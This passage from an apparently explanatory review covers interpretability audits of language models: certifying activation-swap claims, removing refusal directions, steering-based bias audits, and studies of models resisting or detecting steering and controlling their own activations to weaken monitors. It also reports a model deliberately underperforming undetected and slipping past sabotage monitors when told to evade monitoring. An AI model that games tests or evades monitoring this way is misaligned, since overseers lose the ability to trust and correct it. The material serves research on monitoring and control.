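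A swap can replace a whole activation or only its component along one direction. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the first run gives (3, 1), with a projection of 2.6 onto v, and the second gives (1, 0), with a projection of 0.6. Swapping only the component along v subtracts 2v from (3, 1), giving (1.8, −0.6). The second run determines the size of the change, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose it. Very broad swaps are uninformative because copying the entire final activation will always reproduce the second run's answer. The informative swaps are small ones that still change the answer.

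### What finite experiments can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's internal workings. Their central quantity, D*, is the information each trial provides, on average, for telling the real network apart from the most similar network in which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that wrongly certifies a false claim with probability at most α needs on average at least

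ln(1/α) ÷ D*

trials. For a swap that either succeeds or fails, D* depends on the true success rate μ and the threshold τ that the auditor wants to show it exceeds:

D* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With α = 5%, showing that a swap works more than 90% of the time takes at least 82 trials if its true success rate is 97%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. The number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold, so an auditor should be wary of claims that only just pass.

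An auditor's access to a model can matter more than the number of trials. He and colleagues built two small networks with identical outputs at a given delay, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain. No number of input-output tests at that delay could distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other in about 17 trials, and recording all four units took about four trials. In another small network, the researchers could not fully determine two hidden units by recording the others, however long they recorded, until they intervened on one of the hidden units. A developer who lets an auditor record activations but not change them may therefore make some questions impossible to answer.

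#### The 16 audits

The researchers then audited seven open chat models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, recalling a country's capital, and answering a four-option question about an object's colour. They swapped the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step, at the last token of the prompt. Each audit went as follows:

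1. On 256 pairs of prompts, measure the effect of swapping each head alone, then search for small sets of heads that work together.
2. Estimate the success rates of the best sets on several thousand further pairs.
3. Before any live test, write down the claims, the candidate sets and the expected number of tests. Each claim has the form "some set of at most k heads changes the answer more than τ of the time", with seven thresholds from 50% to 98% and two values of k for each.
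4. Test the candidates live, with a newly drawn pair each time, until the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of certifying a false claim at 5% or the budget runs out.
5. Check each certified set on 5,000 to 20,000 new pairs.

There were 16 combinations of model and task, with 14 claims each. The table gives the number certified.

| Model | Names | Capitals | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
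| SmolLM2 360M | 13 | 12 | Left out; the model can't do the task |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 14 | Not audited | Not audited |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | Not audited | Not audited |

The researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and skipped one other because they expected it to take too much computation. The three failures were all in the smallest model at the 98% threshold. The sets tested most often there succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time, so the claims are probably true but too close to the threshold to settle in 200,000 tests each. Every certified set also passed the final check, and for 89% of the certificates, the number of tests needed fell within the range predicted in advance.

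Even these modest claims about easy tasks can take many tests to establish. Showing that some set of three heads is enough takes only one example, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every alternative. Ruling out all pairs of heads took 110,000 to 330,000 tests per model, and the researchers could determine the exact size of the smallest set in only six of the 16 combinations. Similarly, showing that a control exists takes an auditor much less work than showing that no second mechanism can bypass it.

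The usual practice is to try many candidates on a batch of prompts and report the best. In experiments where He and colleagues knew the true answer, this practice passed claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own procedure passed none in 3,600 audits. They also followed one GPT-2 model through training and found that the smallest set of heads reaching 95% grew from two to three, then shrank back to two, while accuracy barely changed. A passing audit of one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the two behave alike.

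#### The refusal audit

The same procedure works for directions. He et al. tested whether removing some direction stops a model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests, and whether adding one makes it refuse more than 90% of harmless ones. They certified both claims in the five models that refused most harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after removal | Live tests | Harmless requests refused, before and after addition | Live tests |
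|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7% → 1.4% | 200 | 7.5% → 94.5% | 886 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.6% → 0.2% | 120 | 6.9% → 97.9% | 120 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 80.8% → 0.5% | 192 | 0.9% → 98.0% | 328 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.3% → 0.0% | 120 | 1.8% → 99.5% | 120 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% → 0.2% | 200 | 0.8% → 99.8% | 120 |

Results from a sixth model, SmolLM2 1.7B, show why an auditor should run both tests. The model refused 48% of harmful requests, and removing one direction reduced that to zero. But none of the candidate directions could make it refuse even half of the harmless requests. An auditor who tested only removal would have reported a refusal direction as clear as Qwen's.

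The scoring was also crude. It counted a response as a refusal only if the first 12 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so a garbled answer would count as compliance. The tests also don't rule out the further refusal directions that other studies have found, although He and colleagues write that the tests certify that refusals depend on one direction.

### The simple bound from 300 trials

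By the same formula, if a control passes 300 independent random trials without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. A control that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

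A 1% failure rate over a million requests is still 10,000 failures. The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and thirty rewordings of each of ten prompts are much closer to ten trials than to 300. If a developer tried 20 versions of a control and reported the one that never failed, the bound doesn't apply to that version.

Most importantly, the bound covers only inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. A bound from three hundred English prompts would not apply to Swahili, where the Assistant Axis floor acts as a different control. Attackers are a harder case because they look for the rare prompts that fail instead of drawing prompts at random, and they may send one of those prompts 10,000 times.

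### Auditing a model by steering a concept

Interventions can also test for an influence that should be absent. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested models for gender and racial bias by changing their internal representations of gender and race instead of the prompt. The usual test swaps "male" for "female" in the prompt and compares the answers, so it misses bias in a model that responds to subtler cues but not to those words.

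The auditor first decides what the model is for and which concepts should not affect its decisions, then writes test cases with explicit mentions of those concepts removed or made neutral. The auditor then derives a steering vector for each concept. Cyberey and colleagues derived their gender vector from sentences reflecting gender stereotypes and their race vector from texts in two American English dialects. For each test case, the software moves the activation to a neutral point along the vector and then steers it to 11 evenly spaced positions from −1 (male or white) to 1 (female or black). The sensitivity score is the slope of the model's answers across those positions. The model passes if the slope is close enough to zero, by a threshold the auditor has to choose.

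They tried this on general-purpose and specialised open models with seven or eight billion parameters, in four simulated tasks:

- **Trials:** convict or acquit a defendant, or choose between life imprisonment and death, with a short sample of the defendant's speech as the only evidence.
- **Credit:** rate 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad risks.
- **Admissions:** accept or reject a university applicant.
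- **Medicine:** answer medical exam questions about a patient.

Both kinds of test found little bias in most models on admissions and medicine. This is reassuring, because a method that found bias everywhere would be useless. The two kinds gave different results on credit and trials. The table shows how many percentage points less likely (negative) or more likely (positive) the models were to predict bad credit for women.

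| Model | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector | Gender stated in the text | Most strongly gendered first names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.7 | −2.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

Stating the applicant's gender barely affected Llama, but steering indicated a clear bias against men. The researchers checked this result without intervening inside the model by replacing the stated gender with first names. With the most strongly gendered names, the gap was 4.3 points, close to the steering result. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, using names showed a bias in the same direction as steering did, but stating the gender did not.

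This is good evidence that steering found a real bias. But the names test is an input-output test, so anyone who thought of the right inputs could have found the bias without looking inside the model. With steering, the auditors didn't have to guess those inputs. Steering may also exaggerate the bias. When the researchers included names that were at least 90% male or female, Llama's gap fell to 1.3 points. The two kinds of score also aren't quite on the same scale, because the steering score is the change per unit and the full sweep covers two units.

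The trial results are harder to rely on. In Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, steering towards "black" raised convictions by 19.7 points per unit, while comparing the two dialects in the prompt gave a gap of only 2.9. A second race vector, built from different texts, gave 4.6. The direction of the bias stayed the same, but its size depended heavily on the vector. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points. Cyberey and colleagues take this conflict as a sign that prompt-based tests are unreliable. It could equally mean that the models react differently to stated and implied race, in which case an auditor needs both tests and has to know which kind of input the deployed system will receive.

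Steering a concept could also change how much the model relies on other factors. In the credit task, the researchers measured how much of the variation in the answers was due to each main factor, such as credit history. These shares changed by at most 0.01 under steering and by up to 0.07 when the researchers added names, so by this measure steering disturbed the other factors less.

### What eight practitioners trusted

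A person has to decide what the evidence from an intervention proves. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they used steering to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Only one had used steering before.

A sparse autoencoder had split CLIP's activations into components, each with a label and example images. In the first phase, participants could see only how strongly each component was associated with a prediction. In the second, they could turn a component down to zero or up to double its strength and watch the prediction change. In one task, CLIP misclassified objects because of text written over the image. In the other, it assigned women to lower-status jobs than men.

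All eight participants corrected both faults. Before they could steer the model, the two who expressed strong trust in the explanations did so because the explanations seemed plausible. Once they could steer it, six based their trust on how the model responded, which is a better reason. But everyone did the phases in the same order, so some of the change may have come from practice.

Their doubts were sensible:

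- Five volunteered that their causal conclusions had limits, and one described what he or she had seen as only a correlation between the slider and the output.
- Three worried that changing one component might affect others.
- Three said that correcting one image doesn't show that the correction works on others. One of them wanted results on a full test set.
- Two worried that too much steering would make the model worse.

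One participant corrected the text fault on the fourth attempt without recognising the fault or finding the component responsible, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the person understands the problem. Another participant removed a text component, recovered the right answer and called this "a proof for the hypothesis", which overstates what one removal on one image can show. Seven of the eight relied on turning components down and only two tried turning any up, so most tested whether a component was necessary but not whether it was sufficient. Labarta and colleagues suspect that their tool encouraged this by listing the components behind the wrong answer first. Only one participant understood what the slider did.

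Both faults were obvious from the images, so the perfect success rate is weak evidence of how often subtle ones would be found. An auditor looking for a hidden motive would have no such visible cue.

### When several mechanisms pass the same test

The most serious objection to intervention tests is that passing one may not identify the mechanism. In the example that opened this section, removing v stops the refusal. Removing (0.8, −0.6), a direction at right angles to v, also stops it, because that leaves (1.56, 2.08), where the first number is again below 2. Both directions pass the test, although the model's later layers use neither of them as such.

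*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that small networks can be explained in more than one way at every stage of analysis. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal states with a perfect score. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits were also common in trained language models when the model was unsure of its answer, and less common when it was confident. This is a problem for safety audits because the requests that matter are often borderline ones, where the model may be unsure.

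*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers several replies. One is that a network implements a particular algorithm, so there is a right answer to find. The paper responds that the evidence still has to single out that algorithm. Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but many incompatible circuits can remain after researchers select for both accuracy and small size. A third is to judge explanations by their usefulness.

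I think the strongest response for an audit is to claim less, as the method of He and colleagues suggests. The claim that some set of three heads can redirect the answer remains true even if many other sets can do the same. But this weaker claim doesn't identify which set the model ordinarily relies on.

### When an intervention creates an unnatural state

An intervention can also put a model into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They measured such departures in three common intervention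 methods, and note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

Some departures from the model's normal activations are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs but that may happen to produce the expected answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can tell the difference. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to about seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only under some interventions. Switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them.

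Rejecting activations that lie far from natural ones, which the software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags automatically, can fail as a safeguard. In Liu and Chen's pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, because interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others. Algorithms that search for the most effective swap also found the planted pathways readily. When those pathways involved unusual activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the algorithms' successes on that task depended on them. Searching harder for an intervention that works can therefore produce weaker evidence that the signal causes the behaviour.

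Liu and Chen's alternative holds each later neuron within the range it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, AUROCs fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version recovered some of the loss, but not reliably.

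The problem seems rare in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons when the researchers barred the search from using the genuine signal. The low figures are encouraging, but the check behind them can miss unnatural combinations of neuron values.

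Grant and colleagues stress that how much this matters depends on the claim. If a developer adds a vector to a deployed model, the model actually runs in the altered state, so testing the vector at its deployed strength tests the real control. The problem is more serious for a claim that an unmodified model refuses because of a particular signal, since the test may put the model in a state it doesn't normally enter. To test that claim, an auditor should prefer swapping activations between real prompts to making large artificial changes, and should check that later layers behave as they do in ordinary refusals.

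## How a model can influence its own control signals

An auditor who reads a probe or steers a model assumes that the model does nothing to alter the measurement. In the running example, the alarm sounds when the projection passes 2, a threshold the developer chose by looking at activations such as (3, 1). If the model could do the same harmful work with an activation of (2, 0.5), the projection would be 1.6 and the alarm would not sound, even though nobody had changed the vector, the threshold or the code.

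Researchers have begun to measure whether models can influence their own control signals. Some models can occasionally recover from steering or report that it is happening, and most can raise a signal on request. These abilities are mostly weak or imprecise, and most of the measurements come from open models.

### Recovering while the steering is still on

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they added a sparse autoencoder direction for an unrelated concept to its activation at every token. They set each direction's strength so that the model's first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each attempt after looking for places where the model openly restarted its answer.

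In one run, researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions. The model explained probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and began again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second attempt contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics, so the steering was still having some effect.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved it in about half of those, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, recovered less than 1% of the time. None of 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart, so steering must have caused the restarts. The largest model had the highest recovery rate, but the models also differ in design and training, and five models are too few to separate the effects of size, design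 and training.

The steering code ran normally throughout, so a log would accurately record the control as on, at full strength, for every token, whether the response recovered or stayed off topic. To learn whether the control was effective, an auditor would also need a measure of the result, such as a score for the text. The auditor would need the prompt too, because adding one sentence that told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it went off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%.

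The model does not need to detect the steering to restart its answer. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model off-topic text from steered runs as the start of the copy's own answer. The copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, so off-topic text in the answer seems to be enough to trigger a restart.

How the model then stays on topic is harder to explain. In 447 cases, the researchers compared how well the steered model continued from different starting text. It scored 8.7 with no starting text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after its own correction. Having on-topic text to continue from therefore accounts for about half the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery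 rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so those features contribute, but most recoveries happened without them.

A control that fails 3.8% of the time for this reason would often still be useful. But the figure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses any silent recovery. McKenzie and colleagues also cite Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that adding vectors was less effective in larger models.

The study's most important gap is that it did not steer any model towards refusal or honesty. A model that refuses a harmful request is still responding to the request, so it may have much less reason to "correct" itself than one that has started talking about body positions. Resistance could also be helpful if an attacker did the steering, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish a safety control from an attack.

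### Reporting that steering is happening

Some models can detect steering without being trained to. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. The injected vector represented a word such as "dust" or "poetry". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

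An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the injected word, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. Lindsey also injected the vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions to check that they did not simply make the model say yes to everything. But when the prompt asked only whether anything unusual was happening, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 trials suggested real detection. The model's descriptions of what an injection felt like may be entirely made up, and Lindsey stresses that the model usually failed to detect injections.

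Training makes models far more reliable at detecting injected vectors. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report whether someone had injected a vector and which concept it represented. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
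|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in the main test when there was no injection. Gemma raised false alarms for 6% of random vectors of the same size as the real ones, and its false-alarm rate was 4% to 6% in a separate test that varied where in the prompt the injection occurred. A version of Gemma trained on injections a quarter of the way through the network was useless as a detector because it always reported detecting something.

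The models had learned to recognise one family of vectors rather than interference in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made their training vectors by difference in means, the method auditors use to find refusal directions. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of vectors made by other methods when their cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% when it was below 0.3.

Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, every trained version gave the chosen wrong answer more often than the original, by 4 to 25 percentage points. One reason is that strong steering often made the originals write nonsense, while the trained versions stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also made the Qwen 32B model comply with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from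 1%, and lowered Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%.

These results matter most for audits that use steering as a test. For example, an auditor might steer a model away from recognising a test to see how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. If the model can detect the steering, it has another clue that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did not show a model using that clue to behave differently, but their results mean that auditors cannot safely assume a model is unable to detect steering.

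### Changing activations on request

Lindsey also asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The concept was stronger in the models' activations when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to, but it was above its ordinary level in both cases. All the models in the study showed this basic pattern, including the weakest.

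Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned this task into the Activation Controllability Benchmark and ran it on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences under instructions about ten concepts, such as bread. The researchers projected the activations onto a direction for the concept and compared the result with the same sentence copied without an instruction:

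d′ = (mean projection with the instruction − mean projection without it) ÷ standard deviation without it

If the projection averages 10 across the sentences, with a standard deviation of 2, and rises to 22 under the instruction, d′ is 6. Four of the benchmark's six measures follow this pattern or a close variant, one compares layers, and one is a rank correlation. The table gives the scores of three models.

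| Measure | What it tests | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Raising the concept | 13.96 | 6.08 | 0.83 |
| Suppress | Pushing it below its ordinary level | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Dial Rank | Putting four requested intensities in the right order (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Temporal Control | Raising it only in the requested part of the sentence | 4.82 | 3.44 | 0.18 |
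| Coverage | Raising it on every type of word | 3.42 | 1.78 | −0.11 |
| Layer Targeting | Raising it only at a requested layer | 0.027 | 0.034 | −0.002 |
| Overall score, S | All six together | 0.538 | 0.351 | 0.072 |

To combine the measures, Kowalski and colleagues convert each to a scale where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. They take the geometric mean, G, and rescale it as S = 2G − 1, so a model with no control scores 0. The 25 models scored between 0.059 and 0.538. The geometric mean penalises a low value on any one measure. No model could target a layer, so even a model with full control on the other five measures would score only about 0.78.

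This control is coarse. Most models could activate a concept and adjust its strength, but when told not to think about it, they usually reduced it only to about the level it had without any instruction. They were better at placing the concept at the end of a sentence than at the beginning or in the middle. Their control was concentrated in the later half of the network, and Kowalski and colleagues suggest that developers could place probes at depths where models have less control. However, an early probe would miss whatever the later layers add.

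Neither size nor general ability predicted the score. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, and within most families the newer models scored lower. The lower scores are mildly reassuring, though Kowalski and colleagues caution that newer models may now exert control in ways the benchmark doesn't capture. Control also seems to develop unintentionally. Two Olmo models, which were never explicitly taught to control their activations, scored between about 0.09 and 0.23 early in training and 0.40 to 0.42 at the end.

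Gemma 3 27B could still raise a concept during a harder task, factoring polynomials, and doing so did not make its answers less accurate. The effect shrank as the problems became harder, and on the hardest set it was no longer clearly above zero.

On the simple copying task, Kowalski and colleagues found that this kind of control could weaken several types of activation monitor. However, the instruction was in the prompt, where anyone reading the transcript would see it. The concepts were also harmless everyday ones, such as bread, and the researchers had not trained their monitors to handle evasion. Deception may be more spread out in the activations than these concepts are, and harder for a model to control.

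### What models can learn from a score

An instruction to think about bread specifies what the model should change. Two studies from autumn 2026 removed most of that guidance by borrowing neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience. In human experiments, researchers show a person's brain activity to them as a number or a picture, such as a circle that grows and shrinks, and the person learns by trial and error to change it.

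The 2025 paper *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* had already reported success with a version of this for language models. In its experiments, a model saw sentences with labels computed from its activations, then had to write a new sentence that would get a given label. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the model could succeed without any access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are all about kindness, the model only has to write another sentence about kindness.

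Aoki and colleagues made the model repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100 that a probe had computed from its activations. Its task was to raise the score. In one condition the score rewarded a positive reading of the sentence, in another a negative reading, and in a third it was random. A model with real control over its activations would push them in opposite directions in the first two conditions.

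In tests with sentences of neutral sentiment, the readings at the middle layer drifted upwards in all three conditions. Across four models, three subjects, five layers and two outcomes, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction. But 24 of the 45 came from the sentiment data, and all the effects were small, at under half a standard deviation. One of the two outcomes was the model's own description of the sentence, so not all 45 results measure activations. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models lack reliable control under these conditions, but note that failure on this task does not prove they lack the ability.

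Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. In their first experiment, a model wrote its own sentences and tried to move a score computed from its own activations. Gemma-4-31B moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its score by 11. But each model moved other models' scores by similar amounts, with no significant advantage on its own. The models had apparently learned which sentences earned good scores, which doesn't require special access to their own internals.

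For the second experiment, the researchers fixed the sentence. They tested ten models with 9 to 32 billion parameters and measured control as

control = (real − random feedback, when told to maximise) − (real − random feedback, when told to minimise)

This removes any drift that the two instructions share. If real feedback raises the score 3 points more than random feedback does under "maximise", and 2 points more under "minimise", the model has 1 point of control. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B had 1.8 points, Qwen3.6-27B 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B 0.4. The other seven models were within 0.2 of zero.

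Baldelli and colleagues then used monitors for safety-related properties such as deception. They chose sentences that the monitors already flagged and asked eight models to raise or lower the score. Averaged over the six monitors, no model lowered the score as instructed. Only Qwen3.5-27B showed any control, about one point, which came from raising the score. Letting the models reason in writing beforehand did not produce lasting control.

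A difference between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict between these results and the benchmark. In the copying task, the concept was unrelated to the sentence, so the model could add it or leave it out. In the monitor experiment, the property was part of the sentence itself, such as the falsehood of a statement the model had to process. This suggests that current models can add an unrelated signal fairly easily but have little control over signals that come from the text they are processing. Larger models may do better.

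In the monitor experiment, a monitor's score for the same sentence also drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random, which is far more than a one-point deliberate change. This drift is a more immediate problem for auditors than deliberate control. An auditor who checks a threshold only on short conversations could be badly wrong about long ones, even if the model has no control over its activations.

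### When less of the reasoning is in writing

Developers currently rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, and the case for internal signals depends partly on how long the chain of thought stays useful. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading the chain of thought was a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to catch an intention to misbehave. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing and whether it works as intended.

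OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes get past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid coded reasoning in ordinary text.

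The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for most output lengths. The trade publication Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra.

OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra behaves better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, a model whose written reasoning was less incriminating would receive fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures against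 the limits of its monitoring.

#### The dispute over recurrent depth

Part of Astra's design, which researchers call recurrent depth or a looped transformer, may make its reasoning harder to follow. Kahn (2026) explains the technique in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*. In an ordinary transformer, a token passes through each layer once. To reason for longer, the model has to write more tokens, which people can read. A looped transformer sends the activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. A block of ten layers that runs five times does 50 layers' worth of computation with no additional text.

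Looping is attractive because it saves money. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The Information, a technology publication, first reported that OpenAI had used looping in Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised that report for causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited the looping so that the reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to architectural changes.

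Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's statement that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Several experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

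The published evidence is not enough to determine how much of Astra's decline comes from looping. That would require comparing two otherwise similar models, one with the loop and one without, or at least a figure for how much computation Astra does between written tokens. Redwood Research has proposed that companies publish such figures for any general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This would reveal a change in design before release.

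A looped model has activations, so auditors can still probe it. But if layer 20 runs five times for each token, "layer 20" no longer identifies a single activation. A log would have to record the pass as well as the layer, and a developer would have to check whether a direction found on the first pass means the same thing on the fifth.

#### Which methods may degrade

The AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* covers the wider problem. In it, Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and they expect it to get worse unless developers intervene. The table summarises their account by method.

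| What reviewers rely on | Its value today | How it may weaken or fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The most informative signal, useful for detecting reward hacking and the gaming of tests | Already under significant pressure |
| Actions alone | A minimum level of oversight when harmful actions are obvious | Not sufficient without other evidence |
| Tests before release | Evidence about capabilities and misalignment | Models may recognise a test and behave differently, which already threatens some audits |
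| Memory and messages between systems | Readable, because systems currently store and send text | Future systems may store vectors, or keep updating their weights after release |
| Activations | A promising backstop, with simple probes in early production use | More advanced methods are too immature to make up for losses elsewhere |
| Training models to be honest or to confess | A possible new source of evidence | May not carry over from training to real use |

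These are judgements, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether architectures that reason without text will become dominant. The account is still useful because it shows how much auditors may have to rely on activations if the chain of thought becomes less informative. Kowalski and colleagues' results suggest that developers should test this fallback before they need it.

### Measuring control without training against the monitor

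Kowalski and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators measure activation control in every new generation of models, much as they already track dangerous capabilities. A marked improvement in timing, or any ability to target a layer, would be a warning that existing monitors might be inadequate. The public scores cover only open models, so the developer of a closed model would have to run the benchmark or give an assessor access to the activations.

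For three of the six measures, Kowalski and colleagues set "full control" just above the best result among their 25 models. A developer comparing model generations should keep these original reference values, because resetting them for a stronger group would lower the score of an unchanged model. The scores are also minimums, because the researchers used simple instructions and didn't search for better ones or train the models, and either step might reveal more control.

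Their other main recommendation is that developers should not train models against activation monitors or the benchmark itself. Suppose a probe flags 1,000 training runs for reward hacking, and the developer lowers the reward for each of them. The number of flags will probably fall, either because the model has stopped cheating or because it still cheats but produces a weaker signal. The probe can't distinguish these outcomes, so the developer can no longer rely on it to detect cheating. Improving the probe itself doesn't create this problem, because it doesn't involve training the model.

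Under this rule, a developer whose probe detects misconduct has to give up the most direct way of using that information to correct the model. The developer can still try to find and fix the cause, for example by searching for faulty training data or closing a loophole in a task, but this takes longer and may not succeed. In the meantime, the developer may have to delay the model or run it with a known fault.

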